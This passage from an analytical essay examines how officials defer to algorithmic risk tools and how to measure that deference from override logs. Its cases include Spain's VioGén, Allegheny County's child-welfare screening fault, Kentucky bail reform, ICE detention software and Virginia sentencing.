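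If a tool takes the subordinate's place, the official keeps formal authority, while the tool or its designer has real authority. This real authority is not de facto authority in Raz's sense, because it involves neither a claim to legitimacy nor a belief that it is legitimate.

When more proposals arrive, the boss investigates the same number as before and approves the rest unexamined, as long as the tool's recommendations stay equally good. Investigating a proposal is useful only if it leads her to reverse it, so the benefit depends on how often she would disagree and how much is at stake. She stops when investigating one more proposal would take more effort than it is worth. Neither the benefit nor the effort depends on how many proposals are waiting.

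Suppose a benefits officer finds it worthwhile to examine 8 files a day and disagrees with the tool on one in ten of those. On a day with 10 files, she approves 2 without reading them and overrides the tool 0.8 times on average, or on 8 percent of all files. On a day with 40 files, she approves 32 without reading them and still overrides the tool 0.8 times on average, which is now 2 percent. The number of recommendations she approves but would have rejected if she had read the files rises from 0.2 to 3.2 a day. Her override rate falls only because she has more files, but an observer might conclude that she has come to trust the tool more.

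A better tool would also get less scrutiny. If she would disagree with only one recommendation in twenty, the benefit of examining a file halves. On the simple assumption that the effort of examining each further file rises in proportion to the number already examined, she would examine 4 files. On a day with 10 files, she would let through an average of 0.3 bad recommendations, compared with 0.2 with the worse tool. On a day with 40 files, she would still let through fewer with the better tool, 1.8 instead of 3.2.

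Aghion and Tirole show that urgency has a similar effect. When delay is harmful, the boss investigates only briefly before approving, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. They also argue that some overload is good for an organization, because subordinates put more work into their proposals when a busy boss is less likely to overrule them. That benefit mostly disappears when the proposals come from software, whose output doesn't improve when its user is busy.

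### Blame avoidance

The political scientist Christopher Hood treats blame avoidance as a general motive in public organizations. He says officeholders limit blame by disputing what happened, shifting responsibility to someone else, and adopting procedures that leave little personal judgment to criticize. Following an algorithm can be one such procedure, and buying it from an outside company can shift responsibility to that company.

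This suggests why it might suit everyone for a tool to be officially optional but followed in practice. If a patient dies after a nurse rejects an alert, the hospital can say that the nurse used her own judgment. If a patient dies after the nurse follows an alert, the nurse can point to it, the hospital can point to the company that supplied it, and the company can point to the manual, which leaves every decision to clinicians. None of them has much reason to make the rules clearer.

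Albright's model covers a single judge who faces a recommendation that someone else has already designed. Blame avoidance could also explain earlier choices, such as which tool an agency buys and what the tool displays. Staff who want protection from blame should prefer an explicit recommendation to a bare score, even if the recommendation adds no information, because a score leaves them responsible for interpreting it. They should also dislike a tool that returns "don't know".

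The weakness of the blame-avoidance theory is that it can fit almost any behavior. A caseworker might avoid blame by following the tool, by overriding it in a cautious direction or by passing the file to a colleague. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say in advance who would be blamed for each outcome.

### Where the predictions differ

If staff follow recommendations to avoid blame, they should follow them more often when their mistakes are likely to become public. A boss who approves recommendations without reading the file, by contrast, would do so even if mistakes stayed secret. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. This would make sense if publicity makes a bad release more damaging for the judge, although the judges may simply have come to think that defendants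 were more dangerous.

Caseload affects how staff respond to advice only in Aghion and Tirole's account. If her caseload were halved, the benefits officer would examine the same number of files, which would be a larger share of the total. The judge and the doctor in the other models weigh every case fully, so halving their caseloads would have no effect.

The theories also predict different mistakes. If staff fear a penalty for being wrong, they would likely still reject obviously bad recommendations and give in mainly on close calls. If they have no time to look, they would likely also approve some bad recommendations that anyone who opened the file would have caught. If rejecting any recommendation means paperwork, they may notice an obvious mistake and approve it anyway.

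If the tool returned "don't know", the overloaded officer would also have much more reason to open the file, because she would have no recommendation to approve. Reading it would be useful in every case, rather than only in the one in ten where she expected to disagree with the tool.

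## What records of overrides show

An organization that logs its tool's recommendations and its staff's decisions can easily count how often staff reject the advice. A low count can mean that staff treat the recommendations as orders, that they agree with them, or that they approve most of them unread, though people often take it as proof of the first explanation.

### Calculating the influence rate

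The influence rate, the share of would-be disagreements in which officials follow the tool, can be calculated from two agreement rates. Let A1 be the share of decisions that match the tool's recommendation when officials can see it, and A0 the share that would match if the same officials decided the same cases without it. On their own, officials would differ from the tool in 1 − A0 of cases. If everyone who would have agreed with the tool anyway still does, the rise in agreement, A1 − A0, consists entirely of cases in which officials gave up a different decision. The influence rate is then:

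influence rate = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

Tools with different override rates can have the same influence on decisions. Suppose a tax office and a housing office each introduce a tool. The share of staff decisions that match the tool's recommendations rises from 90 to 95 percent in the tax office and from 60 to 80 percent in the housing office. Tax inspectors now override 5 percent of recommendations and housing officers 20 percent. Without the tool, the inspectors would have differed from its recommendations in 10 cases out of 100, and they now follow it in 5 of those. The housing officers would have differed in 40 and now follow it in 20. The influence rate, the share of these would-be disagreements in which staff follow the tool, is therefore 50 percent in both offices.

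The formula assumes that nobody moves away from the tool. That assumption can fail if, for example, some officials distrust computers and reject advice they would otherwise have agreed with. Suppose the housing officers followed the tool in 25 of the 40 cases where they would have differed from it, but departed from it in 5 of the 60 where they would have agreed. Agreement is still 80 percent and the formula gives 50 percent, but the true influence rate is 25 out of 40, or 62.5 percent. When people move in both directions, the formula gives a rate that is too low.

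Records of overrides usually don't show how often officials would have made the decision the tool recommended without seeing its recommendation. Researchers can estimate this rate by calculating what the tool would have recommended in cases decided before it was introduced, but only if the cases, staff and policies have stayed much the same. A sudden change in a tool's recommendations can also help, as it did for researchers studying immigration detention in the United States. Without such an estimate, an agreement rate of 95 percent is compatible with almost any degree of influence.

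### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form in the VioGén system. The software adds up the weighted answers and rates her risk of being attacked again, and this risk level determines what protection the police give her. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers could raise the level but not lower it, and that they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. The audit concludes that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are handing their judgment over to the system.

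The 95 percent figure doesn't support that conclusion on its own, because nobody has reported what levels officers would have chosen without the software. The figure is also old. Eticas took it from a 2014 work, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. The police adopted a new version of the form in 2019, but officials still gave a figure of about 95 percent in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have hardly changed, or people may be repeating the old number. In one passage, Eticas also writes that 95 percent of officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from officers keeping it in 95 percent of cases. If 5 percent of officers changed every score and the rest changed none, the problem would be very different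 from one in which every officer changed a few.

Eticas asked the interior ministry for the original data but never received it. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas's report relied on the limited data available.

The figure is also harder to interpret because officers could only raise the level. By the definition of an advisory tool, VioGén was advisory for an officer who thought a level was too low, but not for one who thought it was too high. Suppose that, on their own, officers would have agreed with the software in 75 cases out of 100, chosen a higher level in 10 and chosen a lower one in 15. The rules prevent all 15 reductions, and officers raise the level in 5 of the 10 cases where they would have chosen a higher one. Agreement is then 95 percent, and the formula gives an influence rate of 80 percent. But officers followed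 the software in only 5 of the 10 cases where they disagreed and were free to change the level. The other 15 cases of apparent influence come from the formal rules.

Officers have a reason to raise a woman's risk level, since they could be blamed if she died after a low score, but raising it also creates work. At the time of the audit, moving a woman from medium to high risk meant that police had to reassess her case every 7 days instead of every 30. Eticas also cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, they did not necessarily trust it more.

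Officers may also override the software by changing their own answers on the form, which a count of changed scores would not include. An officer who thinks the risk level is too low could reconsider a doubtful answer, such as one about the man's jealousy, so that the software produces a higher level. The log would then show that the officer accepted the score. Under the current rules, in Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), officers are to complete the initial form as many times as necessary before they send the final report to the court. This is sensible when new facts emerge, but it means that a useful log would have to keep the earlier versions.

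Under the same rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, and can change the result when they have information that justifies it. The Ministerio del Interior calls the forms "semi-actuarial", meaning that a formula produces the level and a professional can then adjust it. The rules don't show how freely officers change the result in practice.

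The most troubling cases are those in which an officer could have raised the risk level and didn't. The Star reports that The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The rules allowed an officer to raise the level in each of those cases, but it isn't clear from the ratings whether the officer saw a danger and deferred to the software, or judged the risk to be no higher than the rating.

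### Profiles of unemployed people in Poland

Poland's job centers ran a similar system until 2019. Software sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles based on interview answers, and the profile determined what kinds of help the person could get. Caseworkers could change a profile but rarely did.

Caseworkers may have kept profiles because they agreed with them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, warns that people may also approve an algorithm's output because they lack the time, context or skills to decide properly, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. A count of changed profiles can't distinguish between these reasons, which call for different remedies. More staff would help a caseworker who lacks time but not one who doesn't understand what the profile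 measures, and training would do little for someone who is avoiding responsibility. As in Spain, the count would also miss any caseworker who got the desired profile by adjusting an answer.

### Why doctors reject so many medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about risks such as a drug they have ordered interacting badly with another that the patient takes. Studies have commonly found that doctors reject most of these alerts, which looks like the opposite of what the Spanish and Polish records show.

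Part of the difference comes from which cases are recorded. VioGén assigns a level in every case, but a medication alert appears only after a doctor has ordered something the software flags. The doctor's order already conflicts with the software's advice, so A0 is close to zero and the influence rate is the share of alerts that the doctor follows. Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 orders, receives 100 alerts and rejects 80 of them. The override rate is 80 percent and the influence rate is 20 percent. But if the hospital counted the absence of an alert as a recommendation to go ahead, it could say that the doctor agreed with the software on 920 of the 1,000 orders.

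The effect of time pressure also depends on how the software presents its advice, so a lack of time can make staff follow one tool and ignore another. A busy police officer saves time by leaving the score as it is, while a busy doctor saves time by dismissing the alert, because following it would mean choosing another drug or changing the dose.

Doctors reject these alerts even though a patient harmed by an interaction could sue them. So the risk of liability isn't always enough to make advice binding, at least when the advice is often irrelevant. Many alerts concern a risk that the doctor already knows about and has decided to accept. Alerts can still be useful when doctors override most of them, because the few they follow may be the ones that prevent serious harm.

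### When the tool showed the wrong score

A better test of whether staff defer to a tool is what they do when it is wrong. Deliberately giving officials false scores about children in danger would be unethical, but officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received such scores because of a technical fault.

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide which reports to send for investigation, using what the caller has told them and the county's records on the family. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that estimates how likely the county is to place each child outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory" flag. Screeners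 can still decide against investigating a flagged report, but they need a supervisor's approval.

The fault made some of the tool's queries to county databases wrongly return zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare services could appear to have none. The county later discovered and disclosed the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score that screeners had seen with the one the tool should have shown. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports about families already under investigation and reports with no score, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

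Screeners clearly took the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have warranted a flag, and afterwards 71 percent. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

The screeners also used their own judgment. They investigated only 66 percent of the cases in which the tool displayed a flag, so they and their supervisors rejected about a third of the "mandatory" investigations. When the flag was an error, they investigated 57 percent. The difference was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. These decisions seem to have been good ones. Investigators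 offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why screeners did so well. They could still see the county's records, which contained the correct information, and they had time to look. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave only a score, without a summary of the family's history that might have discouraged screeners from checking the records themselves.

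However, the comparison between correct and incorrect flags is weaker evidence of the flag's influence than it might seem. Families with a correct flag had worse records than families with an incorrect one, so screeners who had never looked at the tool would also have investigated fewer of the incorrectly flagged families. Measuring the influence of an incorrect flag would require comparing incorrectly flagged families with similar families who had no flag.

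Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, tried to do this with a regression that took account of the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. They analyzed 10,946 reports from after the tool's introduction, which divide as follows:

| | Tool showed no flag | Tool showed a flag |
|---|---|---|
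| Flag not warranted | 8,056 | 41 |
| Flag warranted | 1,958 | 891 |

An incorrect flag seemed to make screeners more likely to investigate a family, but there were only 41 such cases and the result didn't meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Investigations of these families also seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a hint that requiring a supervisor's approval produced some automation bias. Screeners may have found it easier to order an investigation than to argue with a supervisor, but they might also have interpreted the flag as a warning from someone who knew more.

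The fault was also more likely to affect some kinds of family than others, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that screeners noticed but the regression didn't account for. This makes it hard to say exactly how much screeners corrected for the errors, but they were clearly using information other than the displayed score.

The table also shows that screeners investigated 65 percent of the cases that warranted a flag before the tool arrived and 77 percent afterwards. (Both rates are higher than in the earlier paper, but the increase is similar.) The formula then gives an influence rate of 12 out of 35, or about 34 percent. But the tool failed to show a flag in 1,958 of the 2,849 later cases, and screeners investigated those at about the same rate as the ones with a flag. The cases without a flag didn't need a supervisor's approval, so the approval requirement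 can't explain the increase among those families.

Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to worry a screener. Using the tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history when reading the records themselves. If so, the tool changed decisions by changing what screeners looked for, rather than by making them obey. The 34 percent therefore does not measure how often the flag influenced decisions. To calculate that, the researchers would need to know which flags the faulty tool would have shown before August 2016, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

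### What a better log would contain

The Allegheny study was possible because researchers could compare what the tool displayed with what it should have displayed. Any log should record the advice that staff actually saw. Ideally, it would also record what they intended to do before they saw it, at least in a random sample of cases. That would give a direct estimate of A0, although writing down a decision may make people more reluctant to abandon it.

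Recording the time spent on each case would help identify approvals given without thought. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss examines some proposals and approves the rest unread, so her times should fall into two groups, one of several minutes and one of a few seconds. Someone who looks at every file but is afraid to depart from the tool should take longer, perhaps longest on the cases where she eventually gives in. Time is an imperfect guide, because an experienced screener may recognize an obvious case in a few seconds. It would be more informative to check whether times fall on busy days when the cases are just as difficult.

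The log should also show what staff must do to justify a decision in each direction. In Allegheny, a screener needed approval to close a flagged case, but not to investigate a family with a low score. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, but not for following it. If an organization required the same explanation for following the tool as for departing from it, any remaining reluctance to depart would have to come from something other than paperwork. If staff write "agree with score" in every file, the requirement to explain has probably not made them think about the decision.

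Finally, a log should record what happens to staff after a decision goes wrong, whether or not they followed the tool. Suppose that 2 out of 100 overrides and 20 out of 900 accepted recommendations were followed by serious harm. The rates are almost the same, but if managers reprimanded both people who had overridden the tool and none of the 20 who had followed it, staff would soon learn that following it was safer for them. An absence of reprimands would be harder to interpret. Managers may tolerate overrides, or staff may be too afraid of punishment to ever override the tool.

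## Natural experiments in bail, sentencing and immigration detention

When there is no record of what staff would have decided alone, researchers can sometimes estimate it from a sudden change in a tool's recommendations. Decisions made just before the change indicate how officials would have handled the cases just after it without the change. Economists call this a natural experiment because officials receive different advice on similar cases without researchers arranging it.

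Most such events change the prediction and the recommendation together, so officials who decide differently afterwards may be responding to either. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a place where only the recommendation changed.

### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. Throughout that time, officers asked the same twelve questions and gave the same points for each answer. The law recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants took effect on 8 June 2011. A sudden change in decisions on that date can't have come from better predictions, because the scoring hadn't changed.

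The change could have come from other parts of the law, which was about 150 pages long. One part told police to issue citations for many misdemeanors instead of making arrests. That would have left judges with more serious cases on average, so release rates could have changed even if no judge behaved differently. Albright therefore excluded the offenses covered by the citation rule. She kept only initial decisions by district judges about defendants with a single case, which left about 131,000 cases, though her main results table lists 142,466.

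In one comparison, Albright used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a control group. If judges were becoming more lenient for some unrelated reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. She subtracted the change in their release rate from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a method known as difference-in-differences. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The new policy raised that by 15 to 16 percentage points, or about half, while the rate for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

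The size of the effect depends on the denominator. Albright reports the rise relative to the number of people judges were already releasing. The influence rate is the rise divided by the number of people for whom judges would have required money bail. The last column of this table shows the influence rate calculated from her figures.

| Risk score | Released without money bail before the law | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to earlier releases | Influence rate |
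|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 14.8 | about 25% | 37% |
| 13 | 18% | 10.1 | about 60% | 12% |
| All low and moderate | 31% | about 16 | about 50% | 23% |

The relative rise is large for defendants with 13 points because judges had released so few of them before the law. Judges still required money bail from about 72 percent of these defendants afterward. They were more willing to follow the recommendation for people with no risk factors. A recommendation can therefore change many decisions without binding most of the officials who receive it.

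High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared people close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points received a recommendation and one with 14 didn't, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After June 2011, judges released people just below the cut-off 12.7 percentage points more often than people just above it. Judges also heard "moderate" for those below and "high" for those above, and the share with an earlier felony conviction rose from about 40 to 60 percent at the cut-off. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent release rate for defendants with 14 points.

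### Judges who had ignored the risk levels

The subtraction works only if the words "moderate" and "high" had the same effect in both periods. Before the law, officers could choose whether to tell the judge the risk level, but afterwards they had to. If some judges had been deciding without it, part of the 6.2 points may reflect the effect of hearing the prediction rather than the effect of the recommendation.

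To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk. The law made the same recommendation on both sides of that line, so the gap there should reflect only the risk level. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges who heard the level always reacted to it in the same way, the smaller gap before the law implies that they had used the level in only about 80 percent of cases.

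Albright then estimated how much this could matter at the line between moderate and high risk. If the risk level, rather than earlier felony convictions, caused the whole 6.5-point gap that existed there before the law, and judges used the level in 80 percent of cases, then using it in every case would produce a gap of 8.1 points. Judges who newly heard the level would therefore have added about 1.6 points after June 2011, leaving 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation. If the level had no effect, the recommendation accounts for all 6.2 points. Albright concludes that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

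The range depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which comes from less than three months of decisions before the law and from a 2-point difference that could be due to chance. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases, the bottom of the range would be about zero by the same arithmetic.

Albright also ran a test that doesn't depend on this figure. In about 7 percent of cases, the charge was a misdemeanor and the defendant had no risk factors, so judges would have learned nothing new from hearing "low risk." Before the new policy, judges released 66 percent of these defendants without money bail. Under the policy, that rate rose by 14 to 15 percentage points. This increase suggests that the policy did more than inform judges about defendants' risk, and it is better evidence for that than the range.

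### How long the effect lasted

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, had already studied the same law using records from more than a million criminal cases. She found that it changed bail decisions significantly but increased release before trial only slightly. Some defendants released without money bail would probably have paid it anyway. Kentucky's procedure may also have limited the increase, because officers told the court when a defendant hadn't paid within 24 hours, and the judge could then change the bail terms.

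The effect on bail also faded. Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways", she told the outlet.

These findings are compatible with Albright's. Her estimate of about 16 points applies to the roughly 90 percent of defendants with low or moderate risk, which would be about 14 points across all defendants, close to Stevenson's initial figure. Albright's estimates are averages over the first two years, and her data end in June 2013, while Stevenson followed judges for longer. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in July 2013, so the later decline may partly reflect changes in how defendants were classified by risk.

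The decline is hard to explain if judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, because it isn't obvious why the legislature's advice would have protected them less in 2015 than in 2011. Perhaps judges found that the public blamed them anyway. Or they may have complied at first because they expected someone to question their overrides, and stopped when they learned that "flight risk" was a sufficient reason. The figures don't support one explanation over the other, but they show that an effect measured soon after a change can be a poor guide to how officials will behave once they are used to it.

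### Immigration detention without release recommendations

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain the noncitizens it arrests. The software could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date and found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent of all decisions.

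Hausman explains that ICE had also made the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. The people ICE arrested the week after the change were presumably much like those it had arrested the week before, so officers who judged each case independently would have kept releasing about as many. To do that, they would have had to override the software far more often.

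Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the recommendation and ordered release, which reduced the number of releases further. Some of the apparent compliance therefore came from supervisors reversing officers' decisions. An officer who expects to be overruled has less reason to order a release, since she would have to defend a decision that probably won't stand.

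The ICE study separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions less well than the Kentucky study. ICE changed the software's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, and Hausman could not tell how much each change mattered. If an officer detained someone in July whom she would have released in May, she may have been following the recommendation or reacting to a higher score. Either way, ICE's managers changed detention policy by changing the software, without announcing a new policy.

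Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release people but virtually none of its recommendations to detain them. Hausman suggests that this may reflect the officers' lack of independence. It may also mean that many officers wanted to detain people and ignored the software when it recommended release.

A federal inspector general's audit recommended that ICE adopt a formal policy on when officers should use the software and how they should document their reasons, especially when they depart from its recommendation. Such a policy would improve the records, but it could also add work for officers who depart from the recommendation.

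### Changing the software to suit the officers

ICE used 19 versions of its software between 2012 and 2016, according to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo 2019), which analyzed 1.4 million cases from those years. The Obama administration had intended the software to steer officers toward less punitive decisions. Officers and supervisors could object to a recommendation if they entered an explanation, and at first they did so very often. Officials responded by adding, removing and reweighting risk factors to reduce objections.

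If managers edit the software to match officers' decisions, the agreement rate can become almost meaningless as a measure of the software's influence. Suppose officers want to detain 90 people out of 100, and the software recommends detaining 60 of those 90 and releasing everyone else. Officers who always follow their own judgment agree with it in 70 cases. If managers then edit the software so that it recommends detaining 85 of the 90, agreement rises to 95 percent and the software appears far more influential, although no officer has changed a decision.

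Some changes in how often officers objected had causes other than edits to the software. In the year after the 2012 election, ICE used the same version throughout, yet the rate of objection roughly halved, from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent. As the 2016 election approached, the rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent. Koulish and Calvo also found a measurable change in the days after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Under one version, officers objected more on Thursdays than on Fridays. They objected more often when the software rated someone low risk than when it rated someone high risk, which supports the idea that many officers preferred detention.

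Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm. They argue that it tied detention to the government's enforcement priorities rather than to the risk that a person would flee or endanger the public. They conclude that ICE's changes violated the Constitution by producing automatic detention recommendations for hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people. If they are right about how the algorithm worked, an officer who took "detain" as an instruction from management would have been largely correct, even though the screen presented it as an assessment of risk.

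### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature wanted courts to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to choose candidates for diversion. If an eligible defendant scored below a cut-off, a checkbox on the front page of the judge's worksheet showed a recommendation for "Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or another punishment outside jail, or in more serious cases a shorter jail term instead of prison.

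Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed only 44 percent of these recommendations. Even so, defendants who scored just low enough to receive one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

The overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants didn't change, so if judges diverted more people whose box was ticked, they must have diverted fewer of those whose box was blank. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges must have treated the absence of a recommendation as advice too. The 6-point gap therefore combines greater leniency towards defendants with a tick and greater severity towards those without one. In Kentucky, the treatment of high-risk defendants barely changed, which suggests that judges there didn't react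 to the absence of a recommendation in the same way.

Virginia's judges had a similar tool for sex offenders, but this one recommended harsher sentences, with higher scores raising the recommended maximum by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Defendants just above the lowest cut-off received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it. But sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter on average after Virginia introduced the tool, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. The tool gave no figures for how likely a defendant was to reoffend, so it is hard to see how judges could have learned from it that these defendants were safer than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that judges were more willing to be lenient because they could cite a low score if a lenient sentence went wrong.

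Judges' departures from the advice about nonviolent offenders tended to favor young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. Had judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such departures as a sign that judges had other objectives.

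Some departures had more practical causes. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert low-risk defendants more often when their county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of those the prosecutor and the defense had already agreed on a sentence, so the 44 percent figure may reflect prosecutors' decisions as much as judges'.

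### Guideline scores with mistakes in them

Researchers can learn from Virginia's cut-offs mainly about defendants near them. Mistakes in calculating a recommended sentence can affect any defendant, so researchers can also use them to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the case itself. Suppose two defendants have committed the same offense and have the same criminal record, but an official adds up one worksheet wrongly, so one judge sees a recommendation of 12 months and the other sees 18. If the second defendant receives a longer sentence, the higher recommendation is a likely reason.

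Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used such errors in a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines. According to Albright, they found that recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected sentences, even with the characteristics of the case held constant. Guidelines are much simpler than most predictive software, so the finding suggests that advice doesn't need sophisticated technology to influence decisions.

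This kind of comparison can be misleading because officials may make more mistakes in complicated cases, which may receive unusual sentences for other reasons. Even if the mistakes are random, a judge who follows a wrong recommendation may simply have been persuaded by it.

### Careers, burdens and the direction of advice

The effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put it in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia. The places in these studies differ in several ways that might explain how officials used the tools.

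| | Kentucky bail | ICE detention after June 2017 | Virginia nonviolent sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the official's career | Voters | ICE managers | The legislature, every eight years |
| Burden of rejecting the advice | A few words on the telephone | A written explanation, and a supervisor may reverse the decision | None for refusing to divert |
| What the advice favored | Release without money bail | Detention | Diversion from jail or prison |
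| How often officials followed it | In about 47% of low- and moderate-risk cases | In nearly all cases | In 44% of cases |

Dependence on whoever issued the advice wasn't enough to bind Virginia's judges. They were no more obedient than Kentucky's, even though the legislature that wanted more diversion also decided whether they kept their jobs. They had little reason to fear punishment for individual departures, because the state's sentencing commission reported compliance only for the state as a whole, and compliance didn't become a formal part of reappointment until 2009, several years after the period that Stevenson and Doleac studied.

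Virginia's rules also made it easy for judges to reject a recommendation for diversion. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the range in the state's guidelines. A recommendation for diversion widened that range but kept the usual jail or prison sentence within it, so a judge who ignored the recommendation still complied with the guidelines and didn't have to explain why. At ICE, by contrast, an officer had to explain a release, and a supervisor could then cancel it.

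The direction of the advice may matter even more. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, and ICE officers before 2017, rejected more than half of the recommendations to be lenient, but ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Officials might do this because they worry most about releasing someone who then commits a crime, or because they simply prefer to lock people up, and the raw rates from these places can't distinguish between the two explanations.

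Three institutions that differ in several ways are too few to show which difference matters most. At ICE, managers controlled officers' careers, departing from a recommendation was burdensome, and officers often liked the advice. It would be more useful to study an agency like ICE that recommended release and penalized officers for refusing, or one that recommended detention but gave supervisors no power to reverse a release.

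### Motives that would produce the same figures

Even the Kentucky study, which best isolates the new policy, leaves the judges' motives uncertain. The law also required judges to give a reason if they disagreed with the recommendation, so they could have followed it to avoid explaining themselves, to protect themselves from blame, or out of respect for the legislature. Any of these motives could have produced the same figures. Distinguishing between them would require another policy change, such as dropping the requirement to give a reason while keeping the recommendation.

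The recommendations may also have given judges new information about risk, a possibility that Albright's model leaves out. Judges knew that a defendant was "moderate" risk, but nobody had told them how likely a moderate-risk defendant was to miss court or face a new arrest. A recommendation to release such people may have persuaded judges that the probability was lower than they had assumed, even though the risk levels were the same as before. This explanation is weaker for people with no risk factors and only a misdemeanor charge, whom judges already had strong reason to consider safe.

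Average effects also conceal differences between judges. An influence rate of 23 percent could mean that every judge gave way in about a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with the algorithm, or that about a quarter of judges always gave way and the rest never did. In the second case, the advice might be binding for a minority of judges and irrelevant to the others. Such differences are plausible, since Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia's judges varied greatly in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes toward it.

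The timing of decisions might help show whether judges follow advice for political protection or out of respect for the legislature. In the first case, they should follow lenient recommendations more closely when an election or reappointment is near. In the second, the date should make little difference. Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. This makes the desire for protection plausible, but a judge can have this worry throughout her career without it determining any particular sentence.

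## Credit score cut-offs in mortgage lending

US mortgage lenders usually sell the loans they make and lend the money again, so the buyer's opinion of a borrower can matter as much as their own. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to support home lending. In the 1990s they advised lenders on how to use credit scores, and a score of 620 became a dividing line between easy and difficult applications, although neither company had told lenders to refuse everyone below it.

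The FICO credit score ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment, go bankrupt or have some other credit problem within two years. Nearly all scores are between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) explain in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that the formula uses a person's borrowing history but not their income or savings. A lender therefore needs other information to judge whether an applicant can afford a house.

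### From guidance to a dividing line

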